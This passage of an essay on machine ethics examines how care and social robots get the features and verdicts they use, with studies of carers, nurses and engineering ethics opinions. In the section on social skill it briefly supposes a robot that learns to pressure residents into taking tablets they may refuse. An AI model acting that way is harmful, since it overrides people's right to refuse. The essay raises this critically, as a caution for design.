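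The result depends heavily on the distances between cases, which are based on features that Ramanayake and Nallur chose. Each stored case includes what the robot perceives, facts about the environment, the proposed action and the scores from the formulas above, so the formulas help determine which of the carer's opinions the robot uses. Verdicts from a hundred more carers would make the vote more representative, but the case of a confused resident could still be at distance zero from that of a resident who had made a considered decision.

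The carer's reasons also have to fit the robot's two values, so the robot could not weigh a worry that an alert would embarrass the resident in front of her family.

Ramanayake and Nallur give an example of a preference that their robot cannot represent. A care home might want it to be patient about a missed blood pressure tablet but to send an alert at once about a missed painkiller. No single character can do both, because the robot always treats the blood pressure tablet as more important. A carer could have a good reason for this seemingly perverse preference. For example, a resident with dementia may be in pain and unable to say so. Ramanayake and Nallur suggest representing character differently. Another solution would be to add a feature that records whether the resident can report pain, which a carer might well have proposed if asked.

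### What the ethicists' ratings measured

Ramanayake and Nallur tested the robot on six versions of the dilemma, pairing each of the three medicines with either no earlier missed doses or two. They ran each version with four robots that had different characters. Two favoured autonomy, one cautious and the other willing to take risks. The third leaned slightly towards autonomy and accepted moderate risk, and the fourth favoured wellbeing and accepted high risk.

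All four robots sent an immediate alert, as the carer wanted, when the resident missed a dose of insulin, or a blood pressure tablet after two earlier missed doses. They differed over painkillers. When the resident had already missed two doses, the carer favoured recording the incident, but only the risk-taking robot that favoured autonomy did so. Two others kept reminding her, and the one that favoured wellbeing sent an alert. The carer's verdict influenced what a robot did, but the robot's character settings could override it.

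Two ethicists rated every robot in every version from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 5 (highly acceptable). Their 48 ratings averaged about 4.1. The only rating below 3 was a 2, which one ethicist gave the moderate robot for repeatedly reminding the resident who had already missed two painkillers.

These marks are good, but they are not an independent test of the carer's judgement. Ramanayake and Nallur asked the ethicists to take into account the carer's opinion and the robot's rules and character, so an ethicist who disagreed with the carer could still give a high mark to a robot that followed the carer's advice.

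The ratings also partly measured whether a robot acted according to its settings. When the resident had missed two earlier blood pressure tablets, all four robots sent the same alert at the same moment. One ethicist gave 3 to each of the robots set to favour autonomy, 4 to the moderate one and 5 to the one set to favour wellbeing. The ethicist explained that the robots with an extreme preference for autonomy should have acted on it, even against the expert's opinion. This is a reasonable way to judge whether the settings work, but all four robots treated the resident the same way.

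Other carers could provide a more independent test by judging the cases without seeing the first carer's opinions. Asking them what else they would want to know before deciding might also reveal missing features. One carer's opinions cannot show how much carers disagree, yet the robot's standard explanation for breaking a rule is that the action is "considered desirable by experts".

### An ethical teacher with a fixed list of conditions

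*Care Robots Learning Rules of Ethical Behavior* (Dyoub, Costantini and Letteri, 2022) describes a robot that learns explicit rules from a human supervisor. The robot, Hal, works in a care home and asks an "ethical teacher" called Robin about unfamiliar situations. Hal and Robin are characters in worked examples that demonstrate the learning method.

In one scenario, a resident, Carla, asks Hal to take insulin for her from another resident, Dave. Robin asks whether Dave is diabetic, since taking his insulin could harm him. Hal then learns from six short examples, three of which Robin has labelled unethical. The program collects the conditions that held in each unethical example and generalises them into the rule that taking insulin from someone is unethical unless Hal knows that the person is not diabetic.

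The teacher in the story supplies the missing feature by asking a question, but Dyoub and colleagues had already supplied it in the program. They had to declare in advance which conditions could appear in a rule. Apart from the person and the time, the only condition allowed in the insulin example was whether Hal knew that the person was not diabetic. The method could learn how to use that condition, but it could not find new ones.

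The list leaves out Dave's consent, so the rule allows taking insulin from a resident known not to be diabetic even if he has not agreed. The rule also does not account for whether Dave has insulin to spare or how urgently Carla needs it. Robin could label a new example "unethical" because Dave had said no, but Hal could not record the reason.

In the other example, Dave asks Hal to take him to the bar for a coffee during the COVID-19 pandemic. Hal learns that going out is unethical for a resident who has tested positive. This rule permits the outing if Hal does not know whether Dave is infected, whereas the insulin rule forbids taking the insulin if Hal does not know whether he is diabetic. Either default might be defensible, but both follow from how the authors wrote the conditions and examples. Robin never considers whether Hal should treat uncertainty the same way in both cases.

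The rules are easy to read, so a carer could notice that consent was missing and ask a programmer to add it. Dyoub and colleagues acknowledge that they have few training examples and plan to collect many more, but more examples would not add consent to the rules.

### A robot tutor that learns from corrections

Robots can also learn from a supervisor while they work with people. In *Teaching robots social autonomy from in situ human guidance*, Senft, Lemaignan and colleagues tested this with a small humanoid robot and 75 children aged eight to ten in two primary schools in Plymouth. The children played a touchscreen game in which they kept animals alive by working out what each one eats. The robot could encourage a child, repeat the rules, draw attention to something on the screen or move an animal closer to its food.

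The robot started with no information about when to do any of these things. A supervisor chose its actions on a tablet, and the robot soon began to suggest actions. She could accept a suggestion, cancel it or choose something else. If she did nothing, the robot carried out its suggestion after a short delay.

To choose a suggestion, the robot finds the earlier example of each action that is most similar to the present moment. The action's score is that similarity multiplied by 1 if the supervisor approved of the action or by −1 if she rejected it. Suppose the present moment has a similarity of 0.9 to one when she approved of encouraging the child, and 0.95 to one when she rejected repeating the rules. Encouragement scores 0.9 and repeating the rules scores −0.95, so the robot suggests encouragement.

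The supervisor had more influence over features than the carer did. The system described each moment with 210 numbers, such as the animals' energy, the distances between them and the time since the child last touched something. When the supervisor chose an action, she also marked which parts of the game were relevant to it, and the robot compared moments using only the corresponding numbers. She could mark a hungry mouse as relevant, for example, and leave out a distant eagle. But she could select only from the features Senft and colleagues had included, so if she encouraged a child because he looked close to tears, she could not add his distress to them.

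She was a psychology PhD student, not a schoolteacher. She did not know the study's hypotheses and later became one of the paper's authors. The experiment shows that someone without expertise in machine learning can train a robot this way, but it is weaker evidence of what a robot could learn from an experienced teacher.

After 25 supervised sessions, the robot worked alone with another 25 children. It used the same main types of action as the supervisor and timed them similarly, but it used most of them at different frequencies than she had. *LEADOR* (2021), which presents a method for involving domain experts throughout the design of a social robot, cites the study as evidence that people can teach a robot social behaviour while it is in use.

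Children with the supervised or autonomous robot discovered more of the links between animals and their food during the game than children whose robot gave only initial instructions. However, the robot's behaviour made no meaningful difference to how much they learned, as measured by tests before, during and after the game. Senft and colleagues acknowledge that a random or hand-written set of actions might have worked just as well. The robot copied parts of the supervisor's behaviour, but we do not know how useful that behaviour was.

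They had also expected the supervisor to make fewer corrections over time, but she did not. She wrote in her diary that controlling the robot became easy, but that she still tended to stop its suggestions "even when they are valid". The robot learned from cancelled suggestions as if the actions were wrong, which was not always the case. It also made suggestions so often that she sometimes lacked time to evaluate them properly.

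### A fitness coach that an instructor helped to design

Winkle, Lemaignan and colleagues (2020), in *In-Situ Learning from a Domain Expert*, used a similar learning method but involved a practitioner much earlier. Their robot coached people on a treadmill through Couch to 5km, an NHS programme that builds up from short runs to 30-minute runs. A fitness instructor worked with the researchers for 12.5 hours over six sessions to decide what the robot could do and what information it should use.

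In the opening session, the researchers asked for the instructor's recommendations before sharing their own, so he was less likely to simply approve their list. Later he coached a researcher through a mock session, choosing actions on a tablet and saying aloud what he was doing and why. They then watched the video together and discussed what information about the runner might have influenced his choices. This method comes much closer to getting features from the practitioner than asking him for a verdict on somebody else's case would.

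The finished list had 20 inputs, including the runner's heart rate, speed compared with their average, self-reported effort and personality scores, and the instructor's rating of how engaged they were with the programme. The researchers later removed two inputs based on facial expressions because treadmill vibration made them unreliable. A practitioner may be right that a runner's facial expression matters, but the robot can use it only if it can measure it reliably.

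The same instructor then supervised the robot for several weeks. Winkle and colleagues compared the resulting robot with a version that followed fixed rules the instructor had helped to write. He could not write rules for telling jokes or asking a runner to speed up, either because he could find no conditions that would suit everyone or because he thought a mistake would be too risky. Yet he could choose these actions during a session, with the runner in front of him. This fits the idea of tacit judgement, which a person can exercise reliably without being able to state all the cues behind it.

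Nine of the ten participants stayed to the end of the 11-week study, and the robot ran 28 sessions without supervision. Its mix of actions was close to the instructor's. The instructor had identified two runners as needing different approaches, and the trained robot then treated them differently, whereas the rule-following robot treated them almost identically. Some participants said the trained robot had become more helpful. These results are preliminary, and the comparison is not quite fair because the rule-following robot had fewer actions to choose from.

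The robot never learned that doing nothing was sometimes the right choice, so it made a suggestion every time it received new information. Winkle and colleagues had to limit it to one suggestion every 30 seconds. They think the problem came partly from the learning algorithm and partly from how they represented doing nothing. When the instructor stayed silent because a runner needed to concentrate, he was making a judgement, but the system did not treat his silence as an example to learn from.

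The table compares the four robots.

| Robot | Who chose the features | Who gave the verdicts | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medication robot | The authors | One experienced carer | Simulation, with ratings from two ethicists |
| Hal | The authors | The authors, through a fictional teacher | Two worked examples |
| Classroom tutor | The researchers, though the supervisor marked which were relevant | A psychology PhD student | 75 children across three conditions |
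| Fitness coach | A fitness instructor and the researchers | The same instructor | Nine participants and 28 autonomous sessions |

### How far social skill bears on ethics

The tutor and the coach mostly decided when to encourage someone or what to say, and neither had to resolve a serious moral dilemma. Such decisions can still matter ethically, because telling an exhausted runner to speed up could injure them, and a badly timed joke could humiliate them. A care robot would need to judge whether another reminder would help or become harassment. The coach failed to learn when to stay quiet, which would be a serious fault in a robot that gives out medicine.

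But social skill can also serve the wrong aim. Winkle and colleagues describe earlier research in which therapists deliberately used their credibility and their relationship with a patient to maximise compliance. That seems fine when the patient has chosen to do the exercises. A robot that learned the same techniques from a carer might become very good at getting residents to take tablets they have a right to refuse. If its designers measured success by the number of doses taken, they would count this as an improvement.

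The two studies are better evidence about how to teach a robot than about how to make one ethical. Both mainly tested whether the robot could reproduce a person's choices and whether those choices were useful. To test ethical judgement, researchers would need situations in which being helpful, being effective and being respectful required different actions.

### What carers and older people would add

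Draper and Sorell (2016), in *Ethical values and social care robots for older people*, asked 123 people in 21 focus groups in France, the Netherlands and the UK to discuss four stories about people whose wishes conflicted with what their carers or families wanted a robot to do. Some groups consisted of older people, some of family members and other informal carers, and some of paid carers. The study was part of ACCOMPANY, a European project to develop a robot companion for older people living alone.

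In one story, Louis falls about once a week but can usually get up with the robot's help. After one fall he lay on the floor for hours and developed a bladder infection. His daughters-in-law want the robot to alert them whenever he falls, and he refuses. Many participants looked for a compromise, such as an alert only if he stayed in the same place for ten minutes. The robot would then need to record how long he had been on the floor as well as the fall.

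In another story, Maria has leg ulcers and lives with a robot that reminds her to take her antibiotics, move around and keep her leg raised. She appreciates the antibiotic reminders but finds the ones about her leg irritating, because she hardly ever forgets and likes to get comfortable first. A paid carer suggested letting her adjust the schedule. The medication robot's features don't include whether someone needs a reminder or whether another time would suit them better, though both are plausible ethically relevant features.

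Other suggestions depended on relationships and past agreements. Some participants thought that a person who had agreed to have the robot should accept what it did, within limits. Others judged the robot's behaviour by its role. One older person compared a robot helping Louis gamble online with a nurse suggesting a game of poker. A designer could turn some of these considerations into features, such as whether the resident agreed beforehand to an alert, but a score for autonomy alone would not capture them.

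Compromise and negotiation are harder to add because they change the available actions as well as the features. The medication robot can alert, remind or record, but it cannot ask why the resident refused or offer to come back after lunch. A carer who would do either can still only judge the robot's three options. If the carer calls recording "acceptable", that verdict doesn't show whether recording was a good choice or just the least bad of the three.

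Draper and Sorell also warn against persuasion that does not engage with a person's reasons. If someone does not want to walk in the rain, offering to get wet with them does not address their objection. A robot that repeats a reminder without asking about the refusal makes a similar mistake. Participants doubted that a robot could persuade and negotiate as human carers do, and many assumed that a person would have to step in. They were discussing robots from about a decade ago. A robot with a modern language model could at least hold such a conversation, though it might also put more pressure on the resident.

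Participants in these discussions used all six values that Draper and Sorell had already proposed: autonomy, safety, enablement, independence, privacy and social connectedness. They did not clearly add another, so the discussions do not show that the philosophers had chosen the wrong values. Participants tended to give autonomy priority, except where there was a risk of serious harm. The stories were designed to bring out these values, and Draper and Sorell acknowledge that this almost certainly biased the results. Even so, the focus groups contributed mostly by working out what the values required in a particular home. A broad list from philosophers could therefore work well with detailed features from carers.

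Practitioners also have their own interests. Paid carers were generally less willing than the other groups to settle conflicts in the older person's favour, and they pointed out that they had to divide their time among several clients. One said that Louis would have to accept alerts if he wanted support to stay at home. The needs of other clients are a legitimate consideration, but a carer's wish for convenience is easy to mistake for concern about safety. A robot that learned only from paid carers' verdicts could not separate these two motives, so its designers would also need to ask residents.

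*Teaching is a Process* (2026), which proposes a framework for how people teach robots, distinguishes between two roles a teacher can take. A coach guides the robot's behaviour through feedback, while an engineer considers the robot's current configuration inadequate and tries to change it. This distinction helps to explain the limits on the medication robot's carer, who could judge an alert but could not give the robot a way to ask about the refusal. The fitness instructor could do both jobs because he spent 12.5 hours helping to design the robot before he began to train it.

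## Features drawn from engineering ethics opinions and nurses' cues

Few professionals will spend as long on a design team as the fitness instructor did, but designers can learn what they take into account in other ways. Some professionals have to write down the reasons for their decisions, and others can describe what they noticed in a real incident if an interviewer asks the right questions.

### The engineers' board

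The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) set up its Board of Ethical Review in 1954 to give opinions on how the American engineers' code of ethics applies to specific cases. The Board has seven members, all licensed engineers, and has issued more than 650 opinions. An opinion normally sets out the facts and the question, cites provisions of the code, discusses them and reaches a conclusion.

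In Case 90-5, tenants sue the owner of an apartment building over defects that make it unpleasant to live in. The owner's attorney hires Engineer A to inspect the building and testify for the owner. Engineer A finds structural defects that he thinks put the tenants in immediate danger. The attorney tells him to keep this confidential because of the lawsuit, and he does. One provision of the code requires engineers to protect the public, and another forbids them from revealing a client's information without consent. The Board concluded that his silence was unethical.

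The Board also argues from its own earlier opinions. In Case 95-5, an engineer working for a municipality said he had not looked at some pile-driving records because they were outside the scope of his work. The Board condemned him for using data selectively to defend his client. According to NSPE, the Board later found this opinion instructive in a case about another engineer who was acting as an expert, although the facts were somewhat different.

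A provision such as "protect the public" does not specify how serious a danger must be, or how sure the engineer must be of it. McLaren (2003), in *Extensionally Defining Principles and Cases in Ethics*, argues that such principles are difficult, if not impossible, to define so that someone could apply them by deduction alone. But experts who explain a decision often link a principle to particular facts. Over many cases, these links give the principle what philosophers call an extensional definition, which defines a term by its examples, much as a parent might explain "furniture" by pointing at chairs and tables.

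### How SIROCCO encodes and retrieves cases

McLaren built a program, SIROCCO, that uses these links to suggest which code provisions and past opinions may be relevant to a new case, but the user decides the case.

SIROCCO cannot read an opinion in English. Someone first has to translate the story into a restricted language, as a list of facts with their order in time. Each fact combines people or objects with a type of event or situation from a fixed vocabulary. In simplified form, Case 90-5 becomes:

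1. The attorney hires Engineer A.
2. Engineer A learns of a danger to the tenants.
3. After that, the attorney tells Engineer A to keep it confidential.
4. Engineer A withholds the information. This is the conduct in question.

The encoding of a past case also includes the provisions and earlier opinions the Board cited, linked to the facts that made them relevant. The duty to protect the public would be linked to the danger and the silence, and the duty of confidentiality would be linked to the attorney's instruction.

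SIROCCO compares a new case with the stored ones in two stages. It first looks for cases with similar types of fact, without checking who did what to whom. This is quick but crude, because a case in which a client hides a danger from an engineer might look much like one in which an engineer hides a danger from the public. The program then takes the closest matches and tries to line up their facts with those of the new case, so that the people have corresponding roles and the events come in a similar order. Finally, it suggests some of the provisions and opinions attached to the matching facts.

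Case 89-7 would be a natural match for Case 90-5. In both, an engineer inspects an occupied apartment building, learns of a danger and tells nobody. But in Case 89-7 the engineer agreed to keep his report confidential before he learned of the danger, while in Case 90-5 the attorney imposes secrecy afterwards. A person might think this matters, since an engineer who promises confidentiality in advance does not know what he will have to hide. SIROCCO's encoding can record the order of events, which a simple list of features such as "danger" and "confidentiality" could not.

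Translating a case into facts is a source of error, because if two people encode the same story differently, the program works with different features. McLaren and his colleagues built a web tool to help people describe cases consistently, and they tested how much small changes in the description affected the first stage of retrieval.

### How well SIROCCO matched the Board

McLaren compared SIROCCO's suggestions with the provisions and past opinions that the Board itself had cited. His measure was the F-measure, which combines precision *P*, the share of the suggestions that the Board also cited, with recall *R*, the share of the Board's citations that the program found:

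*F* = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

Suppose the Board cites four items and the program suggests six, two of which are among the Board's four. Precision is 2/6, recall is 2/4 and *F* is 0.4.

In his 2006 article *Computational Models of Ethical Reasoning*, McLaren reports that SIROCCO scored an average of 0.21 when only identical items counted, and 0.46 when closely related ones counted too. Both are low in absolute terms. McLaren points out that the program often suggested a provision that arguably applied but that the Board had not cited, which lowers the score without necessarily being a mistake.

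McLaren ran a version of SIROCCO without the links between principles and facts, and it did worse than the full version. So how the Board had connected principles to facts in past cases helped to predict what it would find relevant in new ones, beyond what similar facts could predict alone. SIROCCO also outperformed a program that searched the full text of the opinions, but by the stricter measure its lead over the best such program narrowly missed statistical significance.

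Both versions of SIROCCO used McLaren's vocabulary, so removing the links did not test whether the vocabulary was good. The full-text program used neither the vocabulary nor the links, so we cannot tell how much each contributed to SIROCCO's lead. McLaren also measured agreement with the Board rather than whether the Board was right. If the Board habitually overlooked a kind of harm, a program that also overlooked it would score better.

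### Which features came from the engineers

SIROCCO's features come partly from the Board and partly from McLaren.

| Part of an encoded case | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| The story, including which details to leave out | The Board |
| The relevant provisions and past opinions | The Board |
| The links between provisions and facts | The Board's discussion, as the person encoding it understood it |
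| The available types of fact, and which types count as similar | McLaren |
| The terms for the order of events | McLaren |

The links are the best example so far of practitioner-derived features. Licensed engineers connected public safety to an engineer's silence about structural defects in order to decide a case, not to help a researcher. But a consideration can enter the program only if the vocabulary has a type of fact for it. Suppose the Board treated an engineer more leniently because he was new to the job. If no type of fact covered inexperience, the encoded case would look the same as one about a senior engineer.

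The opinions also leave out most of what seemed irrelevant to the Board, because it writes the facts for readers who want to understand its conclusion. Nobody can recover a feature from an opinion if the Board never noticed it or thought it too obvious to mention.

A more recent program, ProEthica, uses language models to do the encoding. Rauch and Weber (2026) demonstrate it on Case 24-2, which concerns an engineer's use of AI. The program extracts more than 130 items from the opinion and sorts them into nine categories, including roles, principles, obligations, capabilities and constraints. A user reviews the items at each step, and in the demonstration corrected five definitions, approved three new classes and adjusted one causal chain. Rauch and Weber put the nine categories together from the research literature on computational ethics, so researchers again chose the types of feature,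 while the specific features came from the Board's opinion.

One extracted item is that the engineer lacks competence in AI. A reviewer would want this feature, but it seems more like a finding than a raw fact. The text that ProEthica analysed included the Board's own reasoning and conclusions. A new case would have no such text, so someone would have to judge the engineer's competence before the program could use it. *Precedent-Based Professional Role Ethics for AI Decision Analysis* (Rauch, 2025) describes preliminary tests in which ProEthica retrieved relevant precedents and followed professional standards better than a language model alone. Neither that paper nor *ProEthica* gives scores, so it is too early to say whether the language models encode cases as well as people do.

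ProEthica is meant to extend to medicine and law. Rauch notes that SIROCCO's vocabulary was specific to engineering ethics, which would have made it difficult to extend. ProEthica's nine categories, which include "state" and "constraint", are general enough to use in other fields, but someone would still have to find out which states and constraints matter to a nurse.

### Other written decisions, and how they age

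Many professions keep records that researchers could use in this way. *Canary in the Mine* (2025) uses a language model to help identify themes in disciplinary cases from Quebec's engineering regulator, and recommends ethics training based on the kinds of misconduct it found.

Disciplinary records have their own bias, because people complain about conduct that seems wrong. The records can show that engineers get into trouble for approving work they did not check, but they are a poor guide to when checking half the work is good enough, because nobody files a complaint about an engineer who judged that correctly. GenEth needed cases on both sides of a line to learn where the line was, and a disciplinary register mostly has cases on one side. The Board's opinions are better because the Board sometimes finds that an engineer acted ethically.

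Decisions also go out of date. NSPE's *Board of Ethical Review Cases* carries a warning that opinions from before 1980 are included only for historical purposes and may no longer be valid, because the code and the law have changed. A program that treated all the opinions as equally good examples would learn from some that the profession no longer supports. The features might stay relevant longer than the verdicts. Conflicts of interest still matter as they did in 1960, even if the profession has changed its mind about which ones an engineer may accept.

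### How the critical decision method works

Written opinions contain only what their authors managed to put into words. Gary Klein, an American psychologist who studied how fire commanders make decisions, developed the critical decision method with his colleagues in the 1980s to draw out more of what experts know. The interviewer keeps returning to one real incident, because experts who are asked for general rules tend to repeat what textbooks say.

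Klein has retold an incident in which a trainee nurse was looking after a premature baby in a neonatal intensive care unit. An experienced colleague walked past, thought the baby looked wrong and called a doctor. The baby had sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, and recovered after prompt treatment. The table illustrates the steps with this incident, but the answers to the last question are invented.

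| Step | What the interviewer does | What it might produce |
|---|---|---|
| Choose an incident | Asks for a real case in which the person's judgement made a difference, and listens to the whole story | "I looked at her and knew something was wrong." |
| Build a timeline | Goes back over the events in order and marks the points where the person's view changed or they could have acted differently | The baby's temperature had been falling gradually for hours, and the trainee had responded by turning up the warmer. |
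| Probe for cues | Asks at each point what the person saw, heard, expected and wanted to know | The baby's skin was blotchy, her belly was slightly rounded, she was sleepy, and a pinprick on her heel was still bleeding. |
| Ask what-if questions | Changes a detail and asks whether the decision would change, or what a novice would have missed | "With only the bleeding heel I'd have waited. With the belly as well, I'd have called." |

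The trainee had also seen most of these signs. Each was minor, and the temperature was still within the normal range, but the experienced nurse recognised what the signs meant together. A monitoring system would have raised no alarm if it checked each sign against its own limit, or if it recorded only the latest temperature and not the fall. The interview can therefore show how cues combine and change over time, as well as which cues there are.

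### What the neonatal nurses knew

In a study published in 1993, Beth Crandall and Karen Getchell-Reiter used the method with 24 neonatal nurses, who had on average 13 years of nursing experience and about eight in neonatal intensive care. The nurses first described incidents in their own way. When the interviewers then probed for more detail, the nurses described significantly more signs that a baby was in trouble than they had mentioned unprompted.

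The nurses had used 70 cues in these incidents, and 25 of them did not appear in the medical literature. A few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. A developer who built a warning system from textbooks would have missed more than a third of the cues.

A later study, Miletello's *A Cognitive Task Analysis of NICU Nurses Patient Assessment Skills* (1995), used the same method at three hospitals. It included 14 highly experienced nurses, who averaged ten years in neonatal intensive care, and five with between one and three years there. Comparing the two groups could help show which cues nurses learn with experience, although five is a small number for this. Managers had nominated the experienced nurses as experts. They may be good at spotting skill, but they may also favour nurses who work the way the unit prefers.

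That a cue is missing from the literature does not prove that it is a good one. Crandall and Getchell-Reiter had asked for incidents in which the nurses believed they had helped a baby. This is a sensible way to find skilled judgement, but it leaves out the healthy babies who looked just as unwell. Suppose that 2 per cent of babies on a unit are developing an infection, and that a rounded belly appears in 80 per cent of them and in 10 per cent of the others. The chance that a baby with a rounded belly has an infection is

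(0.02 × 0.8) / (0.02 × 0.8 + 0.98 × 0.1) ≈ 14 per cent.

Interviews about infected babies could reveal the 80 per cent but would reveal little about the 10 per cent, which has a large effect on the answer. The interviews are therefore a good source of candidate cues, which someone then has to check against patient records. The original project allowed for some checking. According to its grant record on Grantome, the researchers planned to summarise what they learned in a profile of nursing decisions and have experienced and novice nurses evaluate its validity and usefulness.

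### From clinical cues to ethical ones

The nurses in this research were making a clinical judgment about whether a baby was ill, and everyone agreed that a sick baby should get treatment. Nobody asked the nurses whether to override a parent's wishes or when to stop treatment.

It is hard to find a comparable study of ethical judgement, in which interviewers take practitioners through real incidents, list the ethical considerations that come up and count how many are missing from the ethics literature. The nearest work has other aims. In the 1990s the Swedish researcher Kim Lützén and colleagues developed a questionnaire on nurses' moral sensitivity, meaning their awareness of the ethical side of their work. Nurses rate how far they agree with a set of statements. Their answers measure this sensitivity, but a designer cannot learn from them what a nurse noticed about a particular patient.

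The method would be easy to adapt. An interviewer could ask a carer about one resident who refused a tablet and was rightly left alone, and about another who should not have been. The timeline might show that the second resident had been awake all night. When asked for cues, the carer might say that this resident usually complains about the taste but that morning just turned her head away. The interviewer could then ask whether refusing only one tablet out of four would have made a difference.

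The resident's silence is evidence that she may be confused, which would change how much weight her refusal deserves, but it is not itself a reason to call the doctor. Most of the nurses' 25 new cues would likewise help a machine score a feature that ethicists had already named, such as harm or the capacity to decide, rather than add a new feature to the list. That would still be a large gain, because a feature can't help the resident if the machine can't score it. But a striking result about clinical cues does not show that practitioners know of ethically relevant features that philosophers have missed, although they may know of some.

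Checking the results would also be harder, because no test can confirm that a carer was right to accept a refusal in the way a blood test can confirm that a nurse was right about an infection. Researchers could ask the resident afterwards, or ask other carers and an ethicist whether the cue is a good reason, but their answers would also be judgements, and people may disagree about them.

### The argument that moral perception cannot be codified

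Some philosophers would expect any such list to fail. In *Virtue and Reason* (1979), John McDowell describes a kind person as someone with a reliable sensitivity to what situations require, and argues that no set of rules can capture this sensitivity. However carefully someone wrote the rules, applying them mechanically would sometimes seem wrong, and not because that person had changed their mind.

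McDowell supports this with an example from Ludwig Wittgenstein. A pupil learning to add 2 continues a series correctly up to 1,000, but then writes 1,004, thinking he is going on in the same way. The teacher can offer more examples or another rule, but the pupil could misunderstand those too. Most of us go on correctly because we share a sense of what counts as the same, which comes from living and learning together rather than from a further rule.

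Martha Nussbaum develops a related view from Aristotle, who compared good judgement to the flexible ruler that builders on Lesbos bent to fit the stone. In *The Discernment of Perception*, she argues that practical life keeps producing new situations, that the same consideration can matter differently in different settings, and that some particulars, such as a friendship between two people, do not repeat. She regards principles as useful summaries of past judgements, but thinks they should be set aside when a perceptive person sees something in the case that the principles do not cover.

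Joris Graff applied these ideas to machines in *Moral sensitivity and the limits of artificial moral agents* (2024). He uses "moral sensitivity" for the uncodified skill of recognising which features of a situation are morally relevant and how. He argues that machines that follow fixed rules are too rigid to have this skill, because they cannot respond to the range of factors a sensitive person would notice. Machines that learn from examples are more flexible, but they may generalise in the wrong way, as Wittgenstein's pupil did. This is because, he says, they do not share the human way of life that makes some similarities obvious to us.

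### Does the argument favour practitioners?

If people acquire moral sensitivity through practice, an experienced carer probably has more of it than someone who has only read about care homes, and her decisions will reflect things she cannot put into words. That is a good reason to collect her examples as well as her explanations.

But a machine that learns from her examples still needs a description of each one. In the notation used earlier, φ(*x*) is the list of feature scores for a case and *f* is the rule that turns them into a choice. The claim that nobody can codify morality could mean either of these things:

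- The list of features may be adequate, but nobody can write down *f*.
- No finite list is adequate. Whatever φ contains, there are two cases with the same scores and different right verdicts.

McDowell's argument about rules mainly supports the claim about *f*. That claim favours practitioners' examples, because a machine might learn a rule from many decisions even if nobody could state it. The claim also applies to the fitness instructor, who could choose when to tell a joke but could not write a rule for it. Nussbaum's points about novelty and particular relationships support the claim about φ, which counts against every fixed list of features, including one that practitioners wrote.

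Graff's worry about learning from examples also applies when practitioners supply the examples. Suppose three residents politely refuse a tablet and a fourth shouts while refusing. A carer approves of recording the missed tablet for the first three and of alerting the doctor about the fourth, because the fourth was confused. A machine could easily learn that the shouting was what mattered. A new carer could make the same mistake, but she would probably soon correct it, because she already knows that angry people can be lucid.

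The argument does not establish how often a list will fail. If an unlisted consideration changes the right verdict in one refusal out of a thousand, the best possible rule will be wrong about 0.1 per cent of the time for that reason. In a narrow task, that may be more accurate than a tired person. Graff accepts that artificial moral agents may be feasible in restricted areas of public morality, where sensitivity matters less. Not all philosophers interested in virtue think moral machines are a hopeless aim. Stenseke (2025), in *How to build nice robots*, proposes a virtue-theoretic framework for artificial moral cognition.

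Tolmeijer and colleagues point out that a decision not to act also has a moral dimension, and that keeping machines out of difficult cases deprives people of whatever benefits the machines would have brought. If a device does nothing whenever it cannot classify a refusal, the confused resident goes without help.

The argument is most useful as a reason to keep the list of features open. Practitioners are well suited to extending it because they meet new cases every day, but they need a way to report what they notice. A carer should be able to report that the machine's list lacks a relevant feature, and the designers should then be able to add it. Language models do not need a fixed list in the same way, because they can take a carer's own description as input. However, they can still pick up the wrong similarity from that description, and the carer still has to mention what matters.

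### Explanations made up afterwards

The Board's opinions and the nurses' interviews both depend on people explaining their own judgements, and people can be wrong about their reasons. In an experiment that Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977, shoppers chose the best of four pairs of stockings that were actually identical. They preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one. They explained their choice by the quality of the stockings, and nobody mentioned the position.

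In 2012 Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and Thomas Strandberg surveyed people on moral statements, then used a trick with the paper to reverse two of the statements after people had answered. When the researchers asked participants to discuss their answers, 69 per cent accepted at least one of the reversed statements, and many gave sensible arguments for the opposite of their original answers.

A carer who explains why she left a resident alone may also be finding reasons for a decision she had already made. The Board's members may likewise agree on a conclusion and then look for provisions to support it. McLaren writes of experts who "rationalize" their conclusions.

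The critical decision method offers some protection against invented reasons. Interviewers mostly ask what a person noticed and when, which is easier to report than why they decided. They can also compare the timeline with the patient's notes. If a nurse remembers a falling temperature, the chart will show whether it fell. Answers to the what-if questions are weaker evidence, because they are about imaginary decisions and someone could invent them too. It would be better to give several carers matched cases that differ only in the supposed cue, without telling them which cue is being tested. If their verdicts do not change, the cue probably had little effect on their decisions.

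An explanation written after the decision can still be useful. Suppose the Board's members decided against Engineer A out of sympathy for the tenants, and only later wrote that his silence endangered the public. The danger to the public is still a good reason to condemn the silence. A false account of the Board's thinking is a serious problem for someone trying to predict its decisions, but someone looking for ethically relevant features needs to know whether the stated reason is sound, and other engineers can debate that openly. The Board's public opinions are easier to test this way than a carer's private verdicts, because anyone can object to them and a later Board has to follow them or explain a change.

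### Bias and routine

Sincere experts may also agree on a reason and still be wrong. In 2016 Kelly Hoffman and colleagues asked 222 white American medical students and trainee doctors whether they believed false claims about race, such as that Black people have thicker skin. About half endorsed at least one. This group rated a Black patient's pain lower than a white patient's and made less accurate treatment recommendations.

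An interviewer could easily miss this bias, because a doctor would sincerely report that the patient did not seem to be in much pain. If a designer then added "pain, as the doctor judges it" to the machine's features, the scores would include the bias even though the rule looked fair. Asking more doctors would not help if they shared the bias. Researchers would have to compare how professionals score similar patients from different groups, and ask the patients themselves.

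Experience can also dull perception. A carer who has heard the same refusal every morning for years may stop wondering why. Delacroix (2018) argues in *Taking Turing by surprise?* that habit and certainty can stop people from experiencing morally important surprise, the kind that makes them reconsider their understanding of the world or their place in it. She thinks such surprise is often what prevents atrocities.

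But Delacroix also argues that habit makes surprise possible, because without habits we would have no settled expectations for an event to upset. The experienced nurse could tell that something was wrong with the baby because she had seen thousands of healthy ones. The trainee missed it, although she had fewer habits to blind her. On this view, the remedy for routine is to keep experienced people alert rather than replace them with newcomers, who would overlook most of what matters.

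Machines that learn from experienced people can make the problem worse. Delacroix describes a weakness in a common type of statistical learning, in which a system becomes more certain with each example until new evidence hardly affects it. Suppose a device starts with no information about whether refusals are considered or confused, and is then trained on 1,000 considered ones. Its estimate of the chance that the next refusal is considered will be 99.9 per cent. If an infection then spreads through the home and the next 20 refusals all come from confusion, the estimate falls only to about 98 per cent. Researchers have found ways to keep some uncertainty in such systems so that they can still detect a change.

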